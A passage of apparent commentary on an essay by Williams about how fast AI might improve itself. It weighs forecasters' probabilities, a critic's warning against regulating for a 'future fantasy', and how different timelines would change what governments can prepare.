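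Williams also concludes that the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. The probabilities are high enough to avoid the usual objection to such reasoning, which is that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can justify almost any precaution. Even the superforecasters' 8 per cent for a threefold speed-up is far higher than the risks people routinely insure their houses against. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that regulating for a "future fantasy" distracts governments from existing technology. That is a reason to regulate for both present and future problems, unless the future problem really is a fantasy, which is the point in dispute.

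The essay is weakest where it emphasises that the believers are right about direction, if not about speed and scale. Nearly everyone expects AI to keep improving and to do more of the work of improving itself, so agreement on direction does little to settle the dispute. Modis would agree about the period before the curve flattens. The same direction is consistent with a thousandfold gain in five years, the same gain in twenty years, or AI that levels off slightly above the best human researchers. A government with twenty years could retrain doctors, rewrite its laws and build power stations, whereas one with five would have to rely on whatever it had already prepared.
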